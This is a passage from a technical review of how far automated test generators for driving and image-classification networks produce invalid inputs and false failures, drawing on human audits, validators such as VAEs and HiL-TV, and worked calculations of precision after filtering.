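The paper's false positive rate of 14.8 percent is a share of all cases, not of reported failures. *AutoMT* reported failures in 44.1 percent of cases, so drivers rejected a third of its reports (14.8 / 44.1), and its precision was about 66 percent. It also missed 39 percent of the cases to which drivers objected. The tool and the drivers agreed on 66.2 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

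One rejected failure came from a rule that a car should slow down in snow. The network kept its speed in the altered video, and drivers thought the road looked safe enough to do so. The developers maintain that slowing down is right in principle. *AutoMT* also missed a failure after adding a red light. The network slowed down, which satisfied the rule for that test, but the drivers expected the car to stop.

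Agreement among the drivers was even lower than in the RMT study. *AutoMT* used a version of Fleiss' kappa, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, and found 0.27 for realism and 0.25 for the predicted motion. None of the four percentages is a whole number of the 118 cases, so they are probably shares of individual ratings, with no vote to settle disagreements. If so, careless answers would push the false share towards one half, and the true figure could be well below a third. But a neutral rating seems to have counted as an objection, which would make the false share look smaller.

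Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in how fast drivers will go in snow, rather than error. In such a case, there may be no single correct answer that voting could identify.

### Random pictures and failing pictures

Another inspection checked whether important things in the scene had survived the alteration. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses one model to write a caption for a picture. A language model then changes a detail in the caption, for example from "cloudy" to "snowy", and a diffusion model redraws the picture from the new caption while following the outlines of the original. The driving pictures came from SHIFT, a computer-generated dataset, and the network under test again labelled pixels.

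Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each of 100 altered driving pictures, and the researchers dropped any question on which fewer than four agreed. The road was still there in 92 of the remaining 93 cases (98.9 percent). Vehicles were still there in all 24 pictures that had a clear verdict. Pedestrians were still there in 11 of 13 (84.6 percent), but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 98 percent.

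If altering a picture removes a pedestrian, the answer counted as correct still includes that pedestrian, so the network is marked wrong for not finding one. The network's errors on pedestrians rose by 34 percentage points in the altered pictures, and some of those errors may involve pedestrians who had vanished. Its accuracy on sidewalks fell much further, from 97 to 38 percent, the largest drop that the paper highlights. No reported inspection supports that figure, because the published survey results cover roads, vehicles and pedestrians but not sidewalks.

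These 100 pictures were a random sample of everything the tool produced, not just of the pictures the network failed on. Invalid pictures can be far more common among the failures. For example, if 1 percent of all pictures are invalid and the network fails on every one of them, but on only 2 percent of the valid ones, then about a third of its failures are false.

Baresi and colleagues did sample failures in a second experiment, on photographs of objects and animals. Workers found that 99.7 percent of 300 random altered pictures still showed the correct object or animal. Among 100 pictures that the network ResNet18 had misclassified, the figure was 82.7 percent. The researchers lowered their average failure rate from 47.0 to 38.9 percent to account for the invalid pictures, an adjustment few other groups have made.

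The two percentages are inconsistent, though. ResNet18 got 53 percent of the altered pictures wrong. If 17 percent of those were invalid, then at least 9 percent of all the altered pictures were, and a random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 invalid pictures, but the workers found one. Baresi and colleagues mention that they used two types of question, so a difference in wording may explain the conflict, in which case the wording affected the workers' answers at least as much as the pictures did.

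### Failures in simulators

Failures in online simulator tests can also be false, even though these tests avoid badly edited photographs. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) started from 1,000 runs of DriveFuzz, a tool that varies simulated traffic scenes, on the open-source driving software Autoware. An automatic check reported a collision, a red-light violation, a lane departure or a stuck car in 169 runs. A manual audit found 13 runs (8 percent) whose failure labels differed from the tool's records, and marked 19 (11 percent) as uncertain.

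That audit covers the failures themselves, but checks only whether the record is accurate. A correctly recorded collision is still a false failure if another car caused it and no driver could have avoided it.

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) checked failures of three lane-keeping systems by rerunning them in other simulators instead of asking people about them. They counted a failure as valid if it recurred in the other simulators. On average, only 47 percent of the failures found with a single simulator were valid, compared with 70 percent when they searched with several simulators at once.

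*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenes in both a simple simulator and a detailed one. At most about a quarter of the simple simulator's failures recurred in the detailed one, but the paper's figures for the two directions of disagreement conflict, so a more exact number isn't possible. The simple simulator also missed some failures. In a sample of scenes that had passed in it, 20 percent failed in the detailed simulator in an emergency-braking test, and 16 percent in a motorway test.

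Checking whether a failure recurs in another simulator takes less effort than having people vote on whether it is genuine, but it is a less direct test. A failure that depends on camera images can't appear in a simulator that gives the software the exact position of every object. Two simulators may also share an unrealistic feature and reproduce the same false failure.

Other studies had people rate realism or safety instead. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) had 30 drivers watch 12 videos of simulated safety violations and rate only how realistically the surrounding cars moved. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024), Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues had 50 people watch simulated drives in virtual reality and rate their safety and realism. The ratings varied with the complexity of the drive and with whether people could control the car's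 speed. The usual automatic check tests only whether the car stays in its lane, so it also passes a car that runs a red light.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

| Inspection | Judges | Cases | Question | Disagreements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | the authors | all 6,339 reported failures | Was the steering in fact safe? | the authors agreed on a verdict | 2% false |
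| Woodlief and colleagues | three authors | all large drops, a tenth of moderate ones | Could the picture be real? | one vote of three rejects | 11% to 43% false for moderate drops, 0% to 75% for larger ones |
| Deng and colleagues | 61 paid drivers | 345 random pairs, mostly passes | Is the prediction reasonable? | ratings summarized | failures rated 6 of 7 for most rules |
| *AutoMT* | 15 drivers | 118 random cases that passed automatic checks | Is the predicted motion reasonable? | no vote reported | a third of failures rejected |
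| Baresi and colleagues, driving pictures | five paid workers per picture | 100 random pictures | Are the road, vehicles and pedestrians still there? | four of five, others dropped | missing in 1%, 0% and 15% |
| Cao and colleagues | not stated | 169 simulator failures | Does the recorded failure match the evidence? | uncertain cases marked | 8% differed, 11% uncertain |

An average of the last column would be meaningless because its percentages measure different things. Some are shares of reported failures, while the 1, 0 and 15 percent are shares of random pictures. Converting between them requires knowing how often the network fails on valid and on invalid pictures. The figures for failures also depend on the rule, the tolerance and the network. Drivers rated RMT's failures an average of 4 out of 7 where trees had replaced buildings and 5 where day had become night, so a different mix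 of rules could have given the same tool a different overall rating.

The questions also lead to opposite verdicts on the same case. If a network labels a truck as a building because a car without a shadow was pasted in front of it, Woodlief and colleagues would reject the failure because the picture is impossible. By the standard Tian and colleagues used, the failure would be genuine because the output is wrong. The workers who judged Baresi and colleagues' pictures would accept the test because the road, the vehicles and the people are still there.

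## How often test generators for image classifiers produce invalid inputs

Tests of image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, are easier to audit than driving tests, where inspections gave very different results partly because drivers disagree about what a car should do. Most people can tell at a glance whether a small picture shows a digit, and which one. If they can't recognise a digit, the input is invalid. If they see a 6 in a picture labelled 5, the alteration has changed the correct answer. Auditors also don't have to set a tolerance, because the network's answer either matches the label or doesn't.

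The best-designed audits therefore use public image collections of digits and objects. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits on a black background. SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers, sometimes with neighbouring digits in view. CIFAR-10 has tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and ImageNet has larger photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 categories.

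### DeepXplore and its patched road scenes

One of the audited tools is DeepXplore. DeepRoad's developers had criticized its road scenes, which contained coloured patches and black holes. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the neuron coverage measure that DeepTest later used, and a way to test without known answers by comparing several networks trained for the same task.

DeepXplore starts from a seed image x that all the networks assign to the same category c. It picks one network, j, at random and changes the image in small steps to increase

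(sum of F_k(x)[c] over the other networks k) − λ₁ × F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ × f_n(x).

Here F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence that the image belongs to class c, f_n(x) is the output of a neuron n that no test has activated yet, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Each step lowers one network's confidence in c, keeps the others' confidence high and pushes the neuron towards activation. When the networks give different answers, DeepXplore counts the image as an error. The disagreement reveals a fault only if the image still has a right answer, because then at least one network must be wrong.

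The formula does not favour recognisable pictures, so Pei and colleagues restricted DeepXplore to three kinds of change. It can lighten or darken the whole image uniformly. It can alter the pixels in one small rectangle, which imitates an attacker blocking part of the camera. Or it can add many tiny black rectangles, which imitate dirt on the lens. This last change has some justification because lenses do get dirty, but the dirt is far out of focus and produces a soft smudge, not sharp-edged rectangles.

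Pei and colleagues tested three versions of NVIDIA's steering network on Udacity images. From 2,000 seeds for each network, DeepXplore found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements. It used only lighting changes for these counts, not the patches and holes, but repeated brightening can erase a picture. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran the published code for DeepXplore and DeepTest in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). Many of the resulting driving images were completely white but kept their original steering angles. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't say how many, so the share of false failures in DeepXplore's driving counts is unknown.

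DeepTest's settings could also easily produce invalid inputs. Its strongest contrast setting triples every pixel value, so anything brighter than a third of the maximum becomes white, and its guided search can also add brightness.

### Scoring images by their resemblance to the training data

The earliest audit used no human judges. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) examined DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. DLFuzz adds faint noise to a seed image, and DeepConcolic calculates which changes would activate chosen neurons. Dola and colleagues measured how well each tool's images matched the classifier's training data.

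They did this with a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which consists of two networks trained together on the classifier's own training images. An encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, each with a range of likely values. A decoder takes a random draw z from those ranges and rebuilds the image, giving an average μ and a spread σ for every pixel. The score is the probability of the original image according to the rebuilt version:

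score(x) = p(x | μ(z), σ(z)).

The VAE rebuilds familiar images accurately and gives them high scores. It rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly and gives them low scores.

Dola and colleagues counted an image as invalid if its score fell below a threshold. They chose the threshold that best separated real digits from images that were certainly invalid, using photographs of clothing for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles for SVHN. The separation was nearly perfect for MNIST and good for SVHN.

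By this standard, 42 percent of the generated tests were invalid on average, but the share ranged from less than 1 percent to 100 percent depending on the tool and classifier. DeepXplore's patches made over 90 percent of its MNIST images invalid for all four classifiers tested. Its tiny black rectangles made less than 1 percent invalid, presumably because they hardly show on a black background. Lighting changes made 94 percent invalid for one classifier, 63 percent for another and less than 1 percent for the other two. Of DLFuzz's images, 36 to 46 percent were invalid for three MNIST classifiers, less than 1 percent for the fourth, and 9 to 20 percent for the SVHN classifiers. Every image from DeepConcolic was invalid, but the tool works from a single seed image, so the result might not hold for other seeds.

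Dola and colleagues repeated the audit with a different generative model, PixelCNN++. It separated digits from clothing as well as the VAE had, but it classified all of DLFuzz's MNIST images as invalid, along with more than 60 percent of its SVHN images. A threshold that separates digits from clothing is evidently not enough to determine whether a slightly noisy digit is still a digit. The 42 percent figure therefore measures unfamiliarity to one particular model and is only a rough guide to what people would reject.

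### How invalid inputs inflate coverage

Ordinary software often checks its input first, so an invalid input exercises only the checking and error-handling code. A neural network has no separate part for rejecting bad input, so an unrecognisable image passes through the same neurons as a good one and counts towards coverage in the same way.

Dola and colleagues showed that invalid inputs can raise neuron coverage in LeNet-1, a digit classifier with 52 neurons. The first 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons, a coverage of 69.2 percent. The first 100 invalid images activated 35. The two sets together activated 42, which raised coverage to 80.8 percent. A tester who saw only the higher figure would think the tests had examined more of the network's useful behaviour than they had. But any 100 extra tests might have raised coverage somewhat, and the comparison doesn't include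 a second batch of valid images to show by how much.

The effect also appeared in other networks. Across eight classifiers, three tools and four coverage measures, invalid tests matched or exceeded the coverage of valid tests in 72 percent of 96 comparisons. The rate varied widely by tool. DeepConcolic produced no valid tests, so all 32 of its comparisons counted toward the 72 percent automatically. By a count of the published results, invalid tests matched or exceeded valid ones in 27 of DeepXplore's 32 comparisons but only 11 of DLFuzz's 32, and in five of those 11 neither group covered anything.

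### What people saw in the pictures

Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge whether images from five test generators were valid. The generators alter images in three ways. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change numbers inside a generative network, which then produces an image from them. DeepJanus, which is model-based, traces a digit as a set of curves, moves the points that control the curves and converts the result back into pixels.

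Each tool produced 100 images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which produced none for ImageNet because it could not represent the photographs as curves. All the images were reported failures because the classifier had given an answer other than the expected one, which was always "5" for the digits and "pizza" for ImageNet. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each image to two of them. The raters chose a category or said that the picture showed no digit or real object. The researchers rejected raters who failed an attention check and dropped images if the two raters disagreed about whether they were valid.

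In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of the remaining images that people recognised as valid. The second is the share of those valid images that kept the expected label.

| Tool | What it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | generative network | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
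| Feature Perturbations | generative network | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | curves | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

On digits, the generative tools mostly made convincing images but often changed which digit they showed. This was clearest with Sinvad's house numbers. People accepted 90 percent of them as house numbers, but only 9 percent of those still showed a 5. Pixel changes usually preserved the label on MNIST and ImageNet, though DeepXplore's lighting changes turned some images almost entirely white or black. DeepJanus represents digits as curves, which worked well on MNIST because curves describe its digits accurately, but badly on SVHN because they reduced colour photographs to black and white outlines.

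DLFuzz's 50 percent on SVHN is puzzling, because faint noise shouldn't turn a 5 into another digit. Some of the original photographs may have been hard to read, or people may have named a digit next to the intended one. Ratings of the unaltered photographs would have shown how often either happened, but the study doesn't report any.

The best-known result of this study is that 84 percent of the generated inputs were valid according to two automatic validators. One was the VAE method from Dola and colleagues. The other was SelfOracle, which Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella built to predict driving failures and which also measures how badly a VAE rebuilds an image. The figure from human judges was 88 percent, averaged in the same way over the three collections.

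Neither figure is the tools' precision, because a valid image whose label has changed still produces a false failure. On average, only 38 percent of the valid SVHN images kept their original label. Combining each tool's share of valid images with the share of those that kept their label gives a precision of about 72 percent on MNIST, 23 percent on SVHN and 76 percent on ImageNet. This counts images on which the raters disagreed as unconfirmed; excluding them raises the SVHN figure only to 31 percent. The results cover only the digit 5 and one kind of food, and other digits might keep their label more or less often.

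### How well the validators agreed with people

The validators agreed with people on 78 percent of images, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people accepted 88 percent of the images, so a program that called every image valid would have agreed with them more often than the validators did.

On MNIST, the validators accepted every image that people had rejected. The worst case was DeepXplore, where the two raters agreed on 93 images, accepting 75 and rejecting 18. The validator from Dola and colleagues accepted all 18 rejected images and only 10 of the 75 accepted ones, an agreement of 11 percent. Real MNIST digits always have a black background, so a readable digit on dark grey differs from the VAE's training data, while a nearly blank image may be easy for the VAE to reconstruct.

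On ImageNet, the validators accepted every input, including images from Sinvad that people saw as meaningless patchworks. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns to reconstruct almost any texture, even when the textures don't form an object.

### Newer generative models

Image generators have improved greatly since those tools appeared, so newer ones might produce fewer invalid inputs. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared VAEs, GANs and Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that produces a picture by gradually removing noise. The five tasks were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet categories, teddy bears and pizzas.

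All three types used the same search procedure. The program started from up to 100 images that the classifier got right and made small random changes to the numbers behind each image. It kept the versions with the smallest gap between the classifier's confidence in the expected category and its highest confidence in any other category. It combined these and changed them again, for up to 250 rounds, and stopped as soon as the classifier gave a wrong answer. Maryam and colleagues ran every search with a small and a large initial step size, then asked 364 people to identify the failing images, with two people per image.

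The table shows the published counts summed across all three generators and both step sizes. An image counts as confirmed only if both raters found it valid and it kept the expected label.

| Task | Reported failures | Valid | Valid with the expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 338 | 203 (60%) | 103 (30%) |
| SVHN | 379 | 132 (35%) | 54 (14%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 351 | 173 (49%) | 84 (24%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 371 | 320 (86%) | 149 (40%) |
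| ImageNet, pizza | 380 | 349 (92%) | 244 (64%) |
| All | 1,819 | 1,177 (65%) | 634 (35%) |

People therefore confirmed about a third of the reported failures. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because images that raters disagreed on count as unconfirmed here. In the earlier study, raters disagreed on about a quarter of the images of house numbers.

The diffusion model had the highest share confirmed overall, at 41 percent, compared with 33 percent for the VAEs and 29 percent for the GANs. It reached 89 percent on pizzas but only 14 percent on MNIST, where the VAEs and GANs both did better. Maryam and colleagues suggest that a model first trained on colour pictures adapts poorly to small grey digits. Their table for CIFAR-10 shows that the diffusion model preserved the labels of 37 images and the GAN 5, which is about seven times as many. They describe this as up to 32 times more,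 but 32 is the difference between the two counts.

The search procedure partly explains the low shares. It reduces the gap between the expected category and the closest competing one, which moves a picture towards the border between the two, where people may also hesitate. A good classifier's border lies close to the human one, so a picture that crosses the classifier's border has often crossed the human one too. Riccio and Tonella support this explanation with an earlier study of theirs, in which failing images were more likely to be invalid when the classifier was of high quality. Other things being equal, improving a network can therefore make the failures such a search finds less reliable.

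A tester can adjust the generator to counter this. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied truncation, which pulls the numbers behind a generated picture towards their average. If w is the list of numbers for one picture and w̄ the average list, the generator uses

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where ψ (psi) runs from just above 0 to 1. Lower values give more typical and less varied pictures. For each setting, two annotators looked at 25 images that had made a classifier change its answer and decided whether each was a valid example of its original category. That one question covers both recognisability and the label.

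On MNIST, they accepted 44 percent without truncation, 80 percent with ψ at 0.6, and 68 percent with ψ at 0.5. The share ranged from 52 to 68 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 88 to 100 percent on photographs of clothing. Samples of 25 are too small to identify the best setting, since the 44 percent result is consistent with a true rate from about 24 to 65 percent. The large difference between clothing and digits is more reliable because it appeared at nearly every setting.

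*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) ranks four generators by how many failures they cause and how little they alter the seed image, but none of its four measures involves asking a person what the altered image shows.

### Whether pursuing coverage makes images less natural

Several of these tools, like DeepTest's guided search, favour images that activate neurons earlier images did not. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether this makes the images worse. They modified two standard methods of fooling a network with small pixel changes by adding a term that rewarded spreading activity more evenly across the network's neurons. They varied the strength of that reward and other settings to produce 2,095 sets of 100 images with different levels of coverage.

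They measured naturalness on CIFAR-10 and Udacity images, using two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two versions of NVIDIA's steering network. They used the Inception Score, which DeepRoad's developers had considered and rejected, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), rather than asking people. The FID compares the features of the altered images with those of the originals, and a larger distance counts as less natural.

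Only one of the 64 correlations showed a strong link between higher coverage and more natural images, while in 44, higher coverage went with less natural images. Many of the 64 were weak or statistically insignificant. For one steering network, with the same activation threshold of 0.2 that DeepTest used, the correlation between coverage and FID was 0.97 with one method of altering images and −0.22 with the other. The results are enough to reject the idea that higher coverage brings more natural tests, but they don't show that higher coverage always makes tests less natural.

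Larger alterations also raise the FID, and increasing coverage may simply require larger alterations. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore present their result as a correlation. They don't call coverage useless, but they recommend pursuing naturalness alongside it.

Newer coverage measures haven't ended the dispute. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that a prominent measure from 2023 breaks two basic rules: adding tests should never lower coverage, and the order of the tests shouldn't matter.

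### From digits to steering angles

Some of these findings apply directly to driving, since the experiments with DeepXplore and with coverage included steering networks. A steering network will return an angle even for a blank white image. A search that keeps altering a road scene until the network's angle changes enough may also produce scenes in which the correct angle has changed. Most of DeepTest's and DeepRoad's failures didn't come from such a search, because both tools mainly apply an alteration once and record the result. The 35 percent from Maryam and colleagues therefore can't be used to estimate the precision of either tool.

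The human part of the audits is harder to transfer to models that predict steering angles. A rater can say whether a picture shows a usable road, much as the workers in Baresi and colleagues' survey did, but nobody can confirm by eye that the correct steering angle is still 3 degrees. Good drivers choose slightly different angles, whereas two raters who both see a 5 agree exactly on the label.

Riccio and Tonella suggest repeating their study on steering by counting a prediction as wrong when its error exceeds a threshold. This threshold would define a reported failure but wouldn't show whether the original angle still applied to the altered picture. Harel-Canada and colleagues turned steering into categories by dividing the range of angles into 25 two-degree intervals. A change from 0.9 to 1.1 degrees can then count as a failure because it crosses a boundary between intervals, while a larger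 change from 1.1 to 2.9 does not.

People could more easily confirm broader categories such as "left", "straight" and "right", but these would miss many of the changes that matter. A 50-pixel sideways shift on a straight, slow road calls for a steering correction of roughly 1 to 3.5 degrees, which some raters would still call "straight".

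## What automatic filters do to a failure count

To avoid inspecting every image by eye, some testers apply a validator to each generated image and run the network only on the images the validator accepts. A tester can also run the network first and apply the validator only to the failures. The final failure count is the same either way, provided that the validator doesn't use the network's answer.

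Many tools have no automatic filter for invalid inputs. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), researchers usually check validity by measuring how far the test images are from the originals, or by looking through examples. A tool described in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) still counts every changed prediction as a failure and scores the realism of its images separately. Because that score describes a whole batch, the tester can't use it to decide which failures to discard.

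### A worked example

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 images, of which 2,000 are invalid. The network fails on half of the invalid images and on 5 percent of the valid ones, which gives 1,000 false failures and 400 genuine ones. The tester then adds a filter that removes 90 percent of the invalid images but also 18 percent of the valid ones.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Valid images | 8,000 | 6,560 |
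| Invalid images | 2,000 | 200 |
| Genuine failures | 400 | 328 |
| False failures | 1,000 | 100 |
| All reported failures | 1,400 | 428 |
| Share of images that are valid | 80% | 97% |
| Precision | 29% | 77% |

The filter discards 72 genuine failures, but it makes the count far more useful because the measured failure rate falls from 14 percent to 6.3 percent, close to the 5 percent rate for valid images.

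In the last two rows, only 3 percent of the remaining images are invalid, but 23 percent of the remaining failures are false, because the network fails on invalid images ten times as often as on valid ones. A validator can therefore classify images very accurately and still leave many false failures in the count.

The effect of any filter on precision depends on one ratio:

genuine/false after = genuine/false before × (share of valid images kept / share of invalid images kept).

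Here that is 0.4 × (0.82 / 0.10) = 3.28, or 328 genuine failures to 100 false ones.

The formula assumes that, within each group, the filter is equally likely to remove failing and passing images. That may be too generous, since an unusual image can cause errors in both the validator and the network. Suppose the filter still removes 18 percent of all valid images, but 60 percent of the valid ones on which the network fails. Only 160 genuine failures then remain, and precision is 62 percent, even though the filter's accuracy on images is unchanged.

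### A recount of 914 real failures

Every image in the audit by Riccio and Tonella was a reported failure, so this calculation can be repeated with real data. The two raters agreed on the validity of 914 images. The table shows the results of applying the audit's two automatic validators to those 914 images.

| | Failures kept | Valid according to people | Valid failures lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 914 | 819 (90%) | none |
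| Validator from Dola and colleagues | 658 | 603 (92%) | 216 |
| SelfOracle | 778 | 712 (92%) | 107 |

Each filter raised the valid share by about two percentage points, but the first also discarded 26 percent of the valid failures and the second 13 percent. All the invalid images they removed came from the house numbers. On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, the validator from Dola and colleagues lowered the valid share from 81 to 36 percent.

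Some of the 819 images had changed their label, which neither validator checks, so the true precision was lower both before and after filtering.

*DiffGAN* (2024) describes a two-stage filter for images on which two classifiers disagree. The first stage uses a GAN's discriminator to reject unrealistic images. The second rejects any remaining image whose structural similarity to the closest real image is below 40 percent. The developers chose this threshold after labelling 1,000 images by hand. In one comparison on handwritten digits, people judged 91 percent of the images that passed the filter valid, against 82 percent for an older tool that used only a discriminator. The two tools also generate images differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the second stage contributed.

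### Asking people about the uncertain cases

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* presents HiL-TV, a validator that refers images to people when it can't classify them confidently. Researchers at the University of Ottawa developed it with SmartInside AI, a company that sells neural networks for detecting faults in power grids. The company had 847 photographs of equipment on utility poles in South Korea and wanted to test for Canadian weather. It used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow at three strengths each, producing 7,623 transformed images.

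Two independent labellers compared each image with its original and rejected it if the equipment had lost important parts, the picture was badly distorted, or the model had added objects that made no sense. Company experts then checked that the images that had passed were realistic and that their labels were still correct, meaning that a cracked insulator was still cracked and an intact one hadn't acquired a crack. After the researchers dropped the images on which the labellers disagreed, 6,493 remained, and only 54 percent of those were valid.

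HiL-TV calculates 13 measures of how a transformed image differs from its original. Some compare pixels, and others compare features that a pretrained network extracts. A simple classifier learns from a small labelled set which combinations of measures indicate a valid image. It then labels every remaining image for which its confidence exceeds a chosen level, such as 80 percent. People label some of the rest, the classifier retrains, and the cycle repeats until every image is labelled. Its training data now includes its own earlier labels, so a confident mistake can reinforce itself.

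The developers tried 720 settings on each of two image sets, the power-grid images and 1,574 pictures from the study in which Hu and colleagues asked people whether they saw a car. The table lists the settings that needed the least labelling to reach 96 and 99 percent accuracy.

| Images | Overall accuracy | Share labelled by people | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 96% | 19.5% | 95% |
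| Power grid | 99% | 43% | 98% |
| Cars and other objects | 96% | 48.8% | 92% |
| Cars and other objects | 99% | 82.1% | 94% |

The last column follows from the other two, because the published accuracy counts every human label as correct. The developers simulated the human labelling by looking up the known answers, so the simulated labels were never wrong. Real labellers had disagreed on about 13 percent of the power-grid images. A new user also wouldn't know in advance which of the 720 settings was best, although the developers found that the type of classifier and the confidence level mattered most.

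Using several measures helped. On the power-grid images, the similarity of extracted features correlated strongly with validity (0.78), but the reconstruction error of a VAE had almost no correlation with it (0.02). The developers suspect that they hadn't adapted the VAE's design to these images. With equal amounts of labelling, HiL-TV was also more accurate than single-measure validators. The paper reports an average advantage of at least 12.9 percentage points, but that figure combines a gain in accuracy with a gain in a different metric. The average advantage in accuracy alone is 12.1 points.

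The study didn't run a network on the images, so HiL-TV's effect on a failure count is unknown. In the comparison with equal labelling, an average of 96.7 percent of the images that HiL-TV accepted were valid. If a network failed on half of the invalid images and 5 percent of the valid ones, as in the worked example, about a quarter of the failures on accepted images would still be false.

The labelling may also take more work than it saves. Labelling 19.5 percent of 10,000 images requires 1,950 judgements, while the worked example has only 1,400 failures, so a tester with one network could inspect them all instead. HiL-TV makes more sense for a company that will test many versions of a network on the same images, because the verdicts can be reused even as the failures change.

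### Checking that the road hasn't moved

In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) redraw the camera view in a driving simulator, for example as a desert or a night scene, while the network under test drives the car. Their validator checks whether the road is still in the same place, which matters most for steering. A segmentation network marks the road in the original and the redrawn image. The validator scores the similarity of the two road shapes from 0 to 1 and rejects the redrawn image if the score is below 0.9.

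This tests label preservation much more directly than unfamiliarity does. It can't detect a change in how slippery the road looks, so Baresi and colleagues excluded rain and snow, which might call for different steering. But they kept "winter" as one of their nine conditions, and a model prompted for winter may well generate snow.

The study compared three ways of editing the images. Instruction-editing redraws the whole picture from a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the road pixels and repaints the rest. Inpainting with refinement does the same, then reworks the whole picture to blend the original and repainted parts. The validator rejected about 48 percent of the images from instruction-editing, less than 1 percent from inpainting and 12 percent from inpainting with refinement.

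To test the validator, Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of original and redrawn images and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction in both images. The validator had accepted half of the pairs and rejected the rest. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 of the pairs.

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted | 48 | 3 |
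| Validator rejected | 16 | 20 |

In the paper, the validator wrongly accepted 3 percent of all 87 pairs (3/87) and wrongly rejected 18 percent (16/87). However, the text describes the 18 percent as a share of valid images, and the conclusion describes the 3 percent as a share of invalid ones. The correct shares are 25 percent of valid images (16 of 64) and 13 percent of invalid ones (3 of 23).

Even the corrected figures apply only to this sample, in which the validator had rejected half of the images. In use it rejects fewer, about 20 percent if the three editing methods contribute equally. When the survey is reweighted to match that rate, the validator accepts roughly 30 percent of invalid images and rejects 11 percent of valid ones. In the worked example, such a filter would raise precision from 29 to 55 percent rather than to 77. This estimate is rough, because only 3 of the 51 accepted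 pairs were invalid, and the true share of invalid pairs among those accepted could be from about 1 to 16 percent. People also failed to agree on 18 of the 54 rejected pairs, compared with 3 of the 54 accepted ones.

Baresi and colleagues then ran four steering networks in the redrawn scenes and counted 600 collisions and departures from the road. Instruction-editing accounted for 411 of them, or 69 percent. The validator also rejected images from this method most often, and people rated the ones it accepted least realistic. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the lack of realism may have misled the networks. The survey doesn't show how many of the 600 failures were false, because people judged images from the diffusion models, whereas the driving tests used a faster network trained to imitate them.

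Small error rates also add up over a driving test. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, so if 6 percent of accepted images showed a different road, as in the survey, a run would include about 120 such images.

Baresi and colleagues also tested a more complex driving system in a simulated city. The redrawn scenes produced 25 red-light violations and three collisions, compared with none in the original scenes. Here the validator also checked the shapes of traffic lights, signs, vehicles and pedestrians. A traffic light has the same shape whether it is red or green, so if the redrawing changed its colour, the image would still pass the check, and any resulting violation would be wrongly counted as a failure of the driving system.

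### Rare conditions that a filter discards

Testers create artificial rain, fog and darkness because their recordings contain too little of these conditions. A validator that learns from ordinary recordings may reject the artificial images, as DeepRoad's validator did with images of real rain. This is a strong objection to validators that measure how closely an input resembles their training data.

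The driving results from Baresi and colleagues show how much such a filter could remove. They used a VAE to sort conditions into levels by how far the images were from the training data, then tested three conditions from each level.

| Distance from the training data | Conditions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Small | sunny, summer, afternoon | 69 |
| Medium | autumn, desert, winter | 168 |
| Large | dust storm, forest, night | 363 |

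A filter that discarded the least familiar third of these conditions would remove 61 percent of the failures. Some of those failures were probably false. But the filter would remove about the same share, 61 of 97 failures, for inpainting, the editing method that best preserved the road.

Losing failures to a filter does more harm if they share a cause. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues treat a fault as detected when a test set contains at least one failure from its cluster, so losing 72 of 400 failures at random would hide few faults. If all 72 happened in heavy snow, the filter could hide the snow fault completely, while the remaining count would look more reliable.

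Failures in snow are irrelevant if the manufacturer does not intend its system to work in snow, which is one defence of familiarity filters. But a filter that excludes failures for this reason should use the manufacturer's list of intended conditions, because the training data may lack conditions that the list includes.
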